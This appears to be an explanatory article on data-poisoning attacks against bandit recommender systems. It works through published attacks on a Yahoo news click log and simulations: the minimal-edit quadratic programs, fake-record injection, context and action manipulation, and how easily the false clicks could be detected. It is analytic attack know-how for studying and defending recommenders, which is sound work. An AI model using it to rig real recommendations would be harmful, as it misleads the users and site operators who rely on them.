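# Poisoning bandit recommender systems: how much false feedback an attack needs, and when that is small

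## How a recommender learns from clicks, and where false feedback can enter

A recommender system is software that chooses which articles, products, videos or advertisements a website visitor sees. Many recommenders rely on a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one option, receives the reward for that option only, and adjusts its later picks. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, and the literature calls each option an arm. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data such an algorithm learns from. Somebody who adds false clicks, or alters genuine ones, can change what later visitors see. Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, mention two possible attackers: a seller who wants more exposure for its products or wants to thwart a competitor's campaign, and an ad publisher who wants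 more revenue at the advertisers' expense.

Papers on these attacks commonly report that a small amount of corruption is enough. "Small" can mean the total change in the recorded rewards, the number of altered clicks, or how slowly either grows over time. An attack that is small by one measure can be large by another.

### A news page with 20 articles

A news page might have 20 articles and one prominent slot. Each time a visitor arrives, the page fills the slot with one article and records whether the visitor clicks on it. This resembles a real case in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018), which used about three hours of a click log from Yahoo's front page on 1 May 2009, when the pool held the same 20 articles throughout. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) had earlier used traffic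 from that page to test an algorithm that several later papers attack.

The 20 articles are the arms. The context is a vector of numbers describing the visitor, which the algorithm receives before it picks an article. Li and colleagues compressed over 1,000 attributes of each Yahoo user (gender, age band, location, past reading on Yahoo) into six numbers. Five measure how strongly the user belonged to each of five groups of readers with similar tastes, and the sixth is a constant. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 for none, so an article's expected reward is its click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the page displayed it.

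In each round the algorithm reads the context, picks an article, receives the reward and adds the new record to its data. It never finds out what the same visitor would have done with the other 19 articles. In this way a bandit differs from an ordinary image classifier, which can use an image's true label to score every possible prediction. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) calls this partial feedback, and points out that a system which never tries the alternatives will reinforce its own biased decisions. The algorithm must therefore use some visits to try articles that do not currently look best (exploration) and show the current leader on the rest (exploitation).

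Partial feedback is also much of the reason poisoning works. The recommender displays an article less often when its estimate for that article is low, whether the cause is bored readers or false records. But only displaying the article again can produce the genuine feedback that could correct the estimate.

The usual yardstick for a bandit algorithm is regret, the reward lost by not always picking the best arm. Over a horizon of $T$ rounds it is

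$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t(a_t^*) - r_t(a_t)\,\big].$$

Here $r_t(a)$ is the reward that article $a$ would earn from the visitor in round $t$, $a_t$ is the article the algorithm picks, and $a_t^*$ is the article with the highest expected reward for that visitor. If 6% of visitors would click the best article, and the page instead shows an article that 4% would click, 1,000 such displays add 20 clicks to the regret. An algorithm that kept making such mistakes at a constant rate would have regret proportional to $T$. Designers aim for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per visit tends to zero.

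### Three rules for picking an article

The simplest rule is epsilon-greedy. With probability $1-\epsilon$ the algorithm picks the article with the highest average reward so far, and with probability $\epsilon$ it picks one at random. Agarwal and colleagues describe a Microsoft system that chose stories for the MSN homepage in 2016 with $\epsilon$ at 33%. On a page with 20 articles, the same setting would give each article at least 1.65% of visits on average, however badly it had done. Theoretical work often lets $\epsilon$ shrink in proportion to $1/t$, so exploration becomes rarer as data accumulate. An attacker who only edits rewards cannot change the random picks.

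UCB, short for upper confidence bound, explores more selectively. It picks the arm with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. In the version that Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, attack, the algorithm displays each article once and then picks the article $i$ with the largest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}},$$

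where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the article's average reward so far, $N_i$ is the number of times the page has displayed it, and $\sigma$ describes how noisy the rewards are. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\sigma = 1/2$ is always a safe choice. Suppose that a page with only three articles has served 1,000 visitors and must now choose for visitor 1,001:

| Article | Displays | Clicks | Click-through rate | Bonus | Total |
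|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 24 | 0.060 | 0.197 | 0.257 |
| B | 350 | 14 | 0.040 | 0.211 | 0.251 |
| C | 250 | 5 | 0.020 | 0.249 | 0.269 |

The page displays article C because it has the least data on C, even though C's click-through rate is a third of A's. If visitors keep ignoring C, its total will fall below A's after 23 more displays, and the page will go back to displaying A.

In the same table, falsely recording five of A's 376 ignored displays as clicks would lift A's total to 0.2696, just above C's 0.2694, so visitor 1,001 would see A. Those five records are 0.5% of the log, but they add about a fifth to A's clicks. A single ignored display of A would then be enough to make the recommender switch back to C.

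*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) studies a close relative of this rule, with the bonus $\sqrt{2\ln t/N_i}$. Cesa-Bianchi's slides, *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, give its regret after $n$ rounds with $K$ arms as at most $(8K/\Delta)\ln n + 5K$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in expected reward between the best arm and the runner-up. Logarithmic growth is very slow, but the constant can be large. With 20 articles and a gap of one percentage point, the bound is about 16,000 times $\ln n$. If all 19 other articles trail the best by that one point, the bound is uninformative until roughly 27 million visits, because before then even a page that never displayed the best article would lose fewer clicks than the bound allows. UCB usually does much better than this bound, but the constant can also matter when a theorem shows that the false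 feedback an attack needs grows logarithmically.

Thompson sampling, the third common rule, explores through random draws. For each article, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over how good the article might be. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) studies a version in which this distribution is a bell curve. The curve's position depends on the article's average reward, and the curve narrows as the article is displayed more often. At every visit, the algorithm draws one random value from each article's distribution and picks the article with the highest value. An article with few displays has a wide curve, so it occasionally produces a very high draw and gets picked. Because the pick is random, an attacker can make the algorithm very likely to pick the target arm (the arm the attacker wants shown), but never certain to.

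### Using what the page knows about the visitor

The rules above treat all visitors alike. A contextual bandit adjusts its estimates to the visitor, and the standard version assumes that an article's expected reward is a linear function of the context $x$: each of the visitor's numbers, multiplied by a weight particular to the article, and then added up. The algorithm estimates these weights for each article $a$ by ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ that keeps the weights moderate when data are scarce:

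$$\hat{\theta}_a = V_a^{-1}X_a^{\top}y_a, \qquad V_a = X_a^{\top}X_a + \lambda I.$$

The rows of $X_a$ are the contexts of past visitors who saw article $a$, and $y_a$ lists their rewards. For a new visitor the algorithm picks the article with the largest value of

$$x^{\top}\hat{\theta}_a + \alpha_a\sqrt{x^{\top}V_a^{-1}x}.$$

The first term is the predicted click-through rate for this visitor. The second is the uncertainty bonus, which is large when few similar visitors have seen the article. The parameter $\alpha_a$ sets the bonus's weight. Li and colleagues call the algorithm LinUCB. In their tests on Yahoo traffic, it drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard context-free bandit.

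If somebody changes the reward of past record $i$, with context $x_i$, by $\delta$, the formula's prediction for a visitor $x$ shifts by exactly $\delta\, x^{\top}V_a^{-1}x_i$. Records from visitors who resemble the target visitor tend to shift the prediction most, so an attacker with access to the whole log can concentrate on those. The estimate for an article with a long history is harder to shift. In the simplest case, where the context is the number 1 and $\lambda = 1$, flipping one record of an article with 400 displays shifts its estimate by 1/401, about a quarter of a percentage point. Editing rewards doesn't change the bonus, which depends only on the contexts.

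### Updates in batches and updates after every click

Textbook bandits update after every round, but websites often update less frequently. Ma and colleagues note that updates commonly happen several times an hour, or at night when few people visit, and that the page follows a fixed policy in between. Liu and Shroff model attacks in both settings. In their offline model, rewards collect in a buffer, the attacker edits the buffer once, and the algorithm then updates on the edited data. In their online model, the algorithm updates after each reward, so the attacker must decide immediately whether to change it. The offline attacker can see the full batch before choosing which records to alter, while the online attacker has less information but can react to the algorithm's behaviour and correct mistakes.

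The MSN system sat between the two. Agarwal and colleagues describe a four-step loop of explore, log, learn and deploy. The front-end server picked a story and logged the context, the pick and the probability of that pick. A separate service waited ten minutes for a click, then joined it to the logged decision. In such a system, a decision with no response gets a default reward such as 0. The joined record went to the learner, and the front-end servers received a new model every five minutes. At thousands of requests per second, the system made hundreds of thousands of decisions between model updates. A false click therefore could not affect recommendations for at least several minutes, but it could then affect a great many visits at once.

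Visitors' browsers sent clicks directly to this system in web requests that carried the decision's identifier. Anyone who controls a browser can choose what it sends about its own visits, unless the operator filters the reports. Changing reports from other people's browsers requires access to a later point in the loop, such as the joining service or the stored log.

### What an attacker may be able to change

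Theorems and experiments on bandit poisoning assume that the attacker has a particular kind of access, and an outsider is much more likely to have some kinds than others.

**Stored rewards.** Ma and colleagues describe an attacker who gets into the website's backend at night and rewrites the day's rewards before the recommender updates. They assume the attacker knows the algorithm and can read all the historical data. Such an attacker could be a dishonest employee or a successful intruder.

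Jun and colleagues place the attacker between the visitors and the algorithm. In each round, the attacker sees which article the page displayed and the true reward, and can change the reward before the algorithm receives it. They argue that this could happen on large websites when the system matches a reward to its article or sends the pair to another module for the update. The attacker does not need to know the articles' true click-through rates, but must stay inside the system throughout the attack.

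**Fake records.** Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, object that an attacker cannot keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real restaurant customers, but can register fake accounts and post reviews. Their attacker leaves genuine feedback alone and adds fake records, each a made-up pair of arm and reward. The rewards must look valid, such as a click or no click, or one to five stars. Unlike an attacker who edits rewards in transit, this one can submit feedback on any article, not only the one on display. This assumes that the learner accepts feedback on an item it never recommended to that account. Review sites generally do, but a system that ties every click to a logged decision, as MSN's did, would not.

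**Contexts.** The attacker changes the algorithm's data about the visitor but not the reward. Garcelon and colleagues give the example of malware that alters the browsing history on a user's computer. Their attack on LinUCB multiplies the context by a large factor whenever the algorithm is about to pick an article other than the target. The visitor's response doesn't change, so the regression fits an ordinary click-through rate to a much larger context and underestimates the article's appeal. With a factor of ten, the estimated weights shrink to about a tenth. This attacker must be able to compute the algorithm's next pick. *Learning to Attack* (2026) drops that requirement. Its attacker observes the true contexts and the picks, but not the rewards or the learner's internal parameters, and can shift each number in a context only by a limited amount.

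**Actions.** In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2020) study an attacker who can change which article the visitor sees. The algorithm chooses article A, the attacker shows the visitor article C instead, and the algorithm records the visitor's response as feedback on A. The attacker can't set the reward directly, only choose which article produces it. Swapping can make every article except the one being promoted look as bad as the worst one on the page, but no worse, so a few swaps are not enough to promote the worst article itself.

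These papers count attack cost in different units, so their figures are not directly comparable:

| What the attacker changes | Unit of attack cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stored rewards | Euclidean length of the vector of reward edits; for binary clicks, also the number of flipped records | Ma and colleagues |
| Rewards in transit | Sum of the absolute changes to rewards | Jun and colleagues |
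| Fake records | Number of injected records; also the sum of the distances between each fake reward and the arm's true mean | Zeng and colleagues |
| Contexts | Sum of the Euclidean lengths of the changes to contexts | Garcelon and colleagues |
| Contexts, by limited amounts | Sum, over rounds and arms, of the largest change to any one number in the context | *Learning to Attack* |
| Actions | Number of rounds with a swapped pick | Liu and Lai |

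### What the attacker wants

The narrowest goal is to have the page show one article to one kind of user. Ma and colleagues define this goal as a target context paired with a target arm, and give the example of an attacker who wants readers from a certain political base to see a certain article. A context describes a type of reader, so many people may share it, particularly when the page uses only six numbers to describe each reader. The attack succeeds if the algorithm picks the target arm for that context after its next update. The goal does not cover later updates, when genuine clicks will have come in.

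A broader goal is to show one article to almost everyone. Jun and colleagues call an attack successful if the algorithm picks the target arm in all but a sublinear number of rounds, so the other 19 articles' combined share of visits tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. The attacker has to mislead the algorithm for the entire period, so what matters is how fast the amount of false feedback needed grows over time. Jun and colleagues also mention that the same methods can hide an article.

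Some attackers may only want the recommender to perform badly. Garcelon and colleagues describe this as ruining the users' experience, which in bandit theory means regret that grows in proportion to $T$. An attack that gives nearly every visit to an inferior article also has this effect. The harm depends on how much worse that article is than the best one, although the attack meets the same definition of success either way. If the best article's click-through rate is 6% and the target's is 5.9%, the page loses one click per 1,000 visits under a completely successful attack. If the target's rate is 1%, the page loses 50.

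### From fake ratings to bandits

Attacks on recommenders are older than research on poisoning bandits. Early attacks added fake user profiles with invented ratings to systems that used collaborative filtering, which recommends to each person what people with similar histories liked. The survey *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024) lists a 2002 paper on promoting items this way. Lam and Riedl's *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* followed in 2004, and the practice is still called shilling. By 2016, Bo Li and colleagues had published poisoning attacks on collaborative filtering based on matrix factorization, which summarizes users and items by short vectors of numbers (cited in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, 2024). In 2018, two papers with overlapping authors described attacks on bandits. Jun and colleagues altered rewards as they arrived,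 and Ma and colleagues rewrote a stored log of news clicks.

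## Rewriting a click log to promote one article

Ma and colleagues look for the smallest edits to a day's stored rewards that make the updated recommender pick a target article $a^*$ for visitors with a target context $x^*$.

### Finding the smallest edits

Let $\Delta_a$ be the list of changes to article $a$'s recorded rewards. After the attack, the regression uses $y_a + \Delta_a$ in place of $y_a$, and the article's UCB for the target visitor becomes

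$$u_a = x^{*\top}V_a^{-1}X_a^{\top}(y_a+\Delta_a) + \alpha_a\sqrt{x^{*\top}V_a^{-1}x^*}.$$

The attacker solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_a \|\Delta_a\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad u_{a^*} \ge u_a + \xi \ \text{ for every } a \neq a^*.$$

The attacker minimizes the squared Euclidean length of all the edits together. The constraints require the target's UCB to exceed every other UCB by at least a margin $\xi$, which Ma and colleagues set to 0.001. If the target only had to be strictly ahead, the attacker could always make the edits slightly smaller, so no smallest solution would exist.

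This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. The objective is quadratic, and the constraints are linear because $V_a$, $X_a$ and the bonus stay fixed. To mislead several types of visitor at once, the attacker adds the same constraints for each type.

The squared objective also determines what the edits look like. Let $g_i = x^{*\top}V_a^{-1}x_i$ be the influence of record $i$ on the prediction for $x^*$. The cheapest way to raise the prediction by an amount $s$ is to set

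$$\Delta_i = \frac{s\,g_i}{\sum_j g_j^2},$$

so every record with any influence at all receives an edit. Squaring makes one large change much more expensive than many small ones. Take article A from the earlier three-article page, with 400 displays, and ignore contexts. Turning five ignored displays into clicks raises its average by 1.25 percentage points, at a squared size of 5. Adding 0.0125 to all 400 rewards raises the average equally, at a squared size of 0.0625. The optimiser therefore prefers to touch all 400 records.

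Ma and colleagues first ran the attack on simulated data, with five arms, ten numbers per context and 1,000 past records. Rewards could be any real number. In each of 100 trials they drew a random target context and chose the arm with the lowest UCB as the target. Every attack succeeded, with a median poisoning effort ratio (the length of the edits divided by that of the original rewards) of 0.26. In one trial that they describe in detail, the UCBs moved as follows:

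| Arm | UCB before | UCB after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 2 (target) | 0.097 | 0.605 |
| 3 | 0.959 | 0.604 |
| 4 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| 5 | 0.818 | 0.604 |

The attacker raises arm 2's UCB and lowers those of arms 3 and 5 to a common level. Lifting arm 2 alone, from 0.097 to 0.960, would require a larger total squared edit, because squaring gives one large change more weight than several smaller ones. If the three arms were equally easy to shift, the best common level would be the average of their original UCBs, about 0.625, and the squared size of the edits would be some 40% lower than for lifting arm 2 alone. The actual level is slightly lower because the arms have different histories. Arms 1 and 4 were already below that level, so the attacker had no reason to change them.

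For arms 3 and 5, the attacker lowered the rewards of past visitors who resembled the target visitor and raised the rewards of those whose context vectors pointed in the opposite direction. In a linear model, raising the rewards of these opposite visitors lowers the arm's predicted reward for the target visitor. The attacker made the reverse changes for arm 2.

### Which visitors an attacker can reach

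The quadratic program may have no solution. Since the bonuses are fixed, an attack can fail for a visitor whose predicted rewards don't respond to any edit. Ma and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when some rival article satisfies two conditions:

- The visitor's context is orthogonal to every context recorded for the target article and for the rival (two vectors are orthogonal if the products of their matching entries add up to zero). The log then contains nothing relevant to this visitor, and both predictions are zero whatever rewards the attacker writes.
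- The rival's bonus plus the margin is larger than the target's bonus.

New records make the first condition harder to meet, because the visitor's context must be orthogonal to each of them too. Ma and colleagues give an example with four articles, contexts of three numbers and one past record per article. The target article's only record is $[2, 0, 0]$, so any context whose first number is zero is orthogonal to it, and the attack is impossible for some visitors with such contexts. After they add one record to a rival's history and one to the target's, two of the three rivals can no longer block an attack on any visitor, except in the meaningless case of a context of all zeros. They conclude that with an ordinary amount of data, the attack is possible for essentially any visitor.

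On the Yahoo page, the theorem excludes almost no users. Every context contains the same constant, and the measures of group membership cannot be negative, so no two contexts are orthogonal. One past display of the target article therefore rules out the first condition.

An attack requires more editing as the log grows. In the simplest case, where the algorithm averages an article's rewards, the length of the edits needed for a given shift, treated as a vector, grows with the square root of the number of records, while the number of flipped clicks needed grows in direct proportion to the number of records. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can write any number as a reward. A click log accepts only 0 and 1, so the attacker may be unable to overcome the large bonus of a rival article that the page has hardly ever displayed.

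### The test on Yahoo's click log

Ma and colleagues used Yahoo data from 7:25 to 10:35 a.m., with the first 8,000 visits as the log to poison and later visits as test data. They attacked OFUL, a relative of LinUCB that calculates its bonus weight $\alpha_a$ from the data, and again chose the article with the lowest UCB as the target.

An edited reward now had to be 0 or 1. Finding the smallest set of records to flip is a combinatorial problem with far too many possible sets to check one by one. Ma and colleagues therefore let the edited rewards take any value between 0 and 1, solved the resulting quadratic program, and then turned every edited reward above a threshold into a click and the rest into non-clicks. They tried 10,000 thresholds and, among those for which the attack succeeded, kept the one that changed the fewest records.

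They did this for three types of visitor, chosen by how often each context occurred in the test data:

| Target visitor type | Visits in test data | Target article | Flipped records | Test visits with a changed pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 5,508 | 8 | 82 | 53.9% |
| Middle | 106 | 3 | 9 | 7.5% |
| Least frequent | 1 | 8 | 19 | 50.4% |

All three attacks succeeded. Every flip turned a non-click on the target article into a click, so the other 19 articles' records didn't change. In the five-arm trial, the attacker also lowered the leading arms' rewards. The rounding probably explains the difference. The best thresholds were low (0.045, 0.191 and 0.044), so a non-click that the program had raised to 0.05 could become a click, while a rival's click that it had lowered to 0.9 went back to 1.

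The program makes larger edits to more influential records, so rounding with a threshold selects the ignored displays that raise the target's prediction most. The totals of 82, 9 and 19 should be close to the minimum for attacks that only add clicks to the target article. An attacker who also deleted a leading rival's clicks might need fewer edits.

Ma and colleagues don't explain why the most frequent visitor type needed more than four times as many flips as the least frequent, although both attacks promoted article 8. A common type probably has more genuine records close to it, which make the estimate harder to change. Three attacks on the same morning's log are too few to show whether the pattern is general.

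The sizes of the two data sets do not add up. Ma and colleagues give a total of 243,667 visits, with 8,000 for training and "the remaining" 163,667 for testing, which leaves 72,000 missing. A training log of 8,000 visits is more plausible than one of 80,000, which would match the total if a zero had been dropped. Ma and colleagues calculate their percentages of flipped records from 8,000. Their other figures imply about 250 clicks in the training log, a click-through rate of about 3% for 8,000 visits and only 0.3% for 80,000. The missing 72,000 visits therefore probably went unused.

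The choice of noise parameter $\sigma$ may also have affected the flip counts. Ma and colleagues set it to 1/4 for clicks, half the value that is always safe for rewards between 0 and 1. This shrinks the uncertainty bonuses, and larger bonuses would have changed the gap between the target and its rivals.

### Effects on everyone else

Changing the estimate for one type of visitor also changes it for others, because the regression uses the same weights for all of them. Ma and colleagues measured this side effect as the fraction of test visits in which the attack changed the algorithm's pick (last column of the table). The most frequent context accounts for about 3.4% of test visits, but the attack on it changed the pick for 53.9% of them all. The attack on the least frequent context, which occurred once, flipped 19 records and changed about 82,000 picks.

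The attacker edited only the target article's records, so the estimates for the other 19 articles stayed the same. Every changed pick was therefore a switch to or from the target article, and most were presumably switches to it, because all the edits were extra clicks. An attack designed to show article 8 to one kind of visitor probably showed it to about half the audience. A seller or a political campaign might prefer this wider exposure to the result they planned.

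Ma and colleagues point out that this also makes the attack easier to notice. An editor who compares each article's share of displays before and after an update would almost certainly notice one that suddenly gets half the page's traffic. The attack on the middle type would be much harder to spot, because it changed only 7.5% of picks and a news page's mix of articles varies anyway.

In simulations with five arms, the median side effect fell from 0.435 to 0.090 and then 0.035 as Ma and colleagues increased the number of entries in each context. They warn that attacks on systems with many user attributes will therefore be hard to detect from side effects, but the Yahoo results give some reason to doubt this. The simulated contexts were spread evenly over all directions, so in high dimensions most of them had little in common with the target. The Yahoo contexts all share a constant and overlap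 in their group memberships, and two of the three attacks spread to half the visits even with six numbers per context. How far an attack spreads seems to depend on how similar the visitors are, as well as on how many attributes the page records.

### What this attacker needs

The attacker needs write access to the stored rewards. To calculate the smallest edits, the attacker also needs every past context and reward, the regression penalty and the formula for the bonus. If the page updates its model at night, the attacker may have hours to make the edits. The MSN system gets a new model every five minutes, so the attacker would have to edit the log almost as fast as it grew.

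Someone with this much access might be able to change the displayed article directly. Editing the log makes more sense for an employee or intruder who can reach the stored data but not the servers that choose articles. It also disguises the change as something the algorithm learned from readers.

The attacker needs some of this knowledge only to keep the edits small. Without knowing the rivals' exact UCBs, an attacker could flip more ignored displays than necessary, concentrating on visitors who resemble the target. The attack would still work, but it would probably affect more of the other visitors. An outsider who can't alter genuine records might still be able to add fake ones before a recommender launches. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies this case.

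The Yahoo test does not cover what happens when real visitors see the promoted article and ignore it. Those non-clicks would enter the next day's log and lower the estimate, so the attacker might have to repeat the attack.

### Editing the log of a simpler recommender

Liu and Shroff apply the same approach to recommenders that treat all visitors alike. If the page has displayed every article at least once, a solution always exists, because the attacker can lower all of a rival's rewards by the same amount until the rival falls below the target. For epsilon-greedy, the attacker only has to give the target the highest average reward. The algorithm still picks an article at random in some rounds. With $K$ articles and exploration probability $\epsilon$, the target therefore appears with probability $1 - \epsilon(K-1)/K$. With 20 articles and the 33% exploration rate used at MSN, even a perfect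 attack would show the target to only about 69% of visitors.

For UCB, the target's average plus bonus must be the highest, which again gives a quadratic program. Thompson sampling is harder because the chance that the target gets the highest random draw has no simple formula. Liu and Shroff instead calculate the probability that each rival's draw beats the target's, and require these probabilities to add up to no more than a chosen failure rate. The sum is never less than the true chance of failure, so an attack that meets the requirement works at least as often as required, though its edits may be larger than necessary.

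In Liu and Shroff's 1,000 simulated trials, each with five arms and 1,000 rounds of data, every attack succeeded. The poisoning effort ratios were below 10% for epsilon-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling, compared with a median of 26% in Ma and colleagues' simulations. Much of the difference probably comes from which algorithm collected the data. Liu and Shroff used logs generated by the algorithm under attack. UCB always picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, which keeps the bounds close together, so a small change to the rewards can give any arm the highest one. Ma and colleagues generated their simulated log with a different selection rule, which left the bounds as far apart as 0.097 and 0.959.

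A small push like this lasts only until the algorithm next updates. If it updates after every visit, it may show the target only once. If it updates nightly, a UCB recommender without contexts will show the target to every visitor for a whole day.

The figure for Thompson sampling may be too low. Liu and Shroff centre each article's bell curve on its average reward divided by $\sigma^2$, whereas the standard version uses the average itself. At their noise level of $\sigma = 0.1$, this puts the centres 100 times further apart, so the attacker needs to give the promoted article only a tiny lead in average reward for it to win nearly every draw.

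### Changing the scorer and leaving the log alone

An attacker may not need to change the log if a model calculates the rewards. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) studies bandits that compare image generators, with each generator as an arm. When the bandit picks a generator, a separate reward model scores a stored image from it. Developers often download such reward models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The attacker can read the stored images but not change them, and alters the reward model's weights before the bandit starts.

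Since the images and their order are fixed, the attacker can calculate in advance what a UCB algorithm will do in every round. If the reward is a linear function of the image data, finding the smallest change in the weights is again a quadratic program. The variables are now the weights, so changing them alters every reward at once. Dictating every pick over $T$ rounds with $K$ arms takes $(T-K)(K-1)$ constraints, while only keeping the best arm from being picked takes $T-K$. A faster method goes through the rounds in order and adds a constraint only when the best arm would otherwise be picked. In Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, the number of constraints this method used often grew only about as fast as $\log T$.

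They prove that a solution exists with probability 1 if the model has more weights than the attack has constraints and the data vary in every direction. With 20 arms and 1,000 rounds, dictating every pick would take more than 18,620 weights. They also show that under stronger assumptions, with $d$ weights and an original weight vector of length 1, the length of the change is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{T^3 \log T\,\log d}{K d}}.$$

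This bound shrinks as $d$ grows, and Hosseini and colleagues conclude that high-dimensional data such as images are especially vulnerable. But the factor $T^3$ is very large. If the unstated constant is 1, then with 20 arms and 1,000 rounds the bound drops below the length of the original weights only when the model has about 8 billion weights. For smaller models, the evidence that the changes are small comes from experiments. Hosseini and colleagues report that carefully chosen changes were highly effective against two image scorers from Hugging Face, one for aesthetic quality and one for how well an image matches its description, while random changes did not work.

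If a recommender learns from a model's estimate of how satisfied each reader was, an attacker could target that scoring model without changing any stored clicks. A news page that learns directly from clicks has no scoring model to attack.

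## One attack measured in several ways

Ma and colleagues measured their attack on Yahoo's most frequent type of visitor in two ways. The attacker flipped 82 of 8,000 records, or 1.0%, and the poisoning effort ratio was 0.572. The same 82 edits look tiny by the first measure and large by the second.

### The poisoning effort ratio

Let $y$ be the list of all the original rewards in the log, and $\Delta$ the list of edits, with a 0 for every record the attacker left alone. The poisoning effort ratio is

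$$\frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{\|y\|_2} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}{\sum_i y_i^2}}.$$

Ma and colleagues divide the length of the edits by the length of the original rewards so that the result doesn't depend on the units. If a shop recorded its revenue in cents instead of dollars, both lengths would be 100 times greater and their ratio would not change.

For clicks the formula becomes very simple. Every original reward is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and the lower sum is just the number of original clicks, $M$. A flip changes a reward by $+1$ or $-1$, and the square of either is 1, so the upper sum is the number of flips, $F$. Therefore

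$$\text{poisoning effort ratio} = \sqrt{F/M}.$$

The number of ignored displays doesn't affect the ratio. Flipping 82 records gives the same ratio whether the log has 251 clicks in 8,000 visits or in 8 million. The square root also understates the differences between attacks, because four times as many flips only double the ratio.

Ma and colleagues don't report how many clicks their log contained, but $M = F/\text{ratio}^2$ gives the number:

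| Target visitor type | Flips | Reported ratio | Implied clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 82 | 0.572 | 250.6 |
| Middle | 9 | 0.189 | 252.0 |
| Least frequent | 19 | 0.275 | 251.2 |

All three attacks started from the same log, so the three results should agree. They differ slightly because Ma and colleagues rounded the ratios. The only whole number that fits all three is 251, which gives a click-through rate of about 3.1%. Ma and colleagues don't state this rate or the conversions below, which are calculated from their published numbers.

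The largest attack made 82 flips, which were 1.0% of the rows but equal to 33% of the genuine clicks. The attacks with 9 and 19 flips were equal to 3.6% and 7.6% of the genuine clicks. After the largest attack, the log contained 333 clicks, and a quarter of them were false.

Ma and colleagues say the ratios are relatively large because most of the original rewards were 0, which makes the denominator small. The arithmetic is correct, but that doesn't make the larger figure misleading. 251 clicks are only modest evidence of which of the page's 20 articles readers like, and 82 false clicks are a lot by comparison.

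### What the flips do to one article

The attacker also put all the false clicks on one article. Measuring their effect requires knowing how often the page had displayed that article. Ma and colleagues don't give this number, but the way Yahoo collected the data suggests a good estimate. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes a group of visitors for whom Yahoo picked articles at random, and uses over four million of their visits from 1 May 2009, the day of Ma and colleagues' test. *contextual* (2018), a paper on software for testing bandit algorithms, also describes the public Yahoo log as a record of randomly chosen articles.

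With 20 articles picked at random, 8,000 visits give each article about 400 displays. If the articles were equally popular, each would have 12 or 13 clicks. On these assumptions, the three attacks compare as follows:

| | 9 flips | 19 flips | 82 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target article | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Share of all rows | 0.11% | 0.24% | 1.0% |
| Share of the target article's rows | 2.25% | 4.75% | 20.5% |
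| Compared with all genuine clicks | 3.6% | 7.6% | 33% |
| Compared with the target's genuine clicks | 72% | 151% | 653% |
| Target's click-through rate (3.1% before) | 5.4% | 7.9% | 23.6% |
| Rise, in standard deviations of ordinary noise | 2.6 | 5.4 | 23.5 |

The last row compares each attack with sampling noise, the variation that would occur without an attack. If 400 visitors each click with probability 0.031, the number of clicks has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400 \times 0.031 \times 0.969}$, or about 3.5. An article expected to get 12 or 13 clicks will therefore usually get between 6 and 20.

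Nobody could mistake the effect of 82 extra clicks for luck, but nine extra clicks would only take an article from 13 clicks to 22. Among 20 equally popular articles, at least one would reach 22 by chance in roughly one log out of six, so an editor who saw an article with 22 clicks would have little reason to investigate.

The targets were probably less popular than the average article, since Ma and colleagues chose the article with the lowest UCB each time. Suppose article 3 had only 6 genuine clicks. Nine more would give it 15, which is 3.7 standard deviations above its true rate but a normal total for this page. Only an editor who already knew the article's usual rate could tell that something was wrong.

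Noise also depends on how much data the editor adds together. Over the whole page, the standard deviation is about 16 clicks. The 19-flip attack is conspicuous in article 8's record but would not be noticeable in the page's total. An attack with 82 flips would still stand out in that total, at about five standard deviations.

Longer logs make the same proportional attack easier to detect. Li and colleagues found that the error in their estimates of articles' click-through rates shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of visits used. They trusted an article's rate as a benchmark for other estimates only if the article had more than 20,000 views, 50 times as many as in this example. If the log were 100 times longer and the attacker made 900 flips instead of 9, the share of rows changed and the poisoning effort ratio would stay the same, but the rise in the article's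 clicks would be 26 standard deviations instead of 2.6.

These calculations treat visits as independent and click-through rates as constant, so they probably understate the real noise. This test log also displays articles equally often, whereas a live bandit would have displayed an unpopular article less. With only 100 displays of article 8, about 21 flips would have raised its click-through rate to the same 23.6%. The attack would have changed only a quarter as large a share of all rows, with the same effect on the article's average.

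### Why a ratio of 0.26 does not mean 26% of the rewards

In Ma and colleagues' simulated test with five arms, the median poisoning effort ratio was 0.26. They conclude that the attacker "needs to only manipulate about 26% of the rewards". This is a mistake, because the ratio compares two lengths and does not count records. In their Yahoo results, the attacker edited 82 of the 8,000 rewards, but the ratio was 0.572, which on the same reading would mean 57% of the rewards, or about 4,600.

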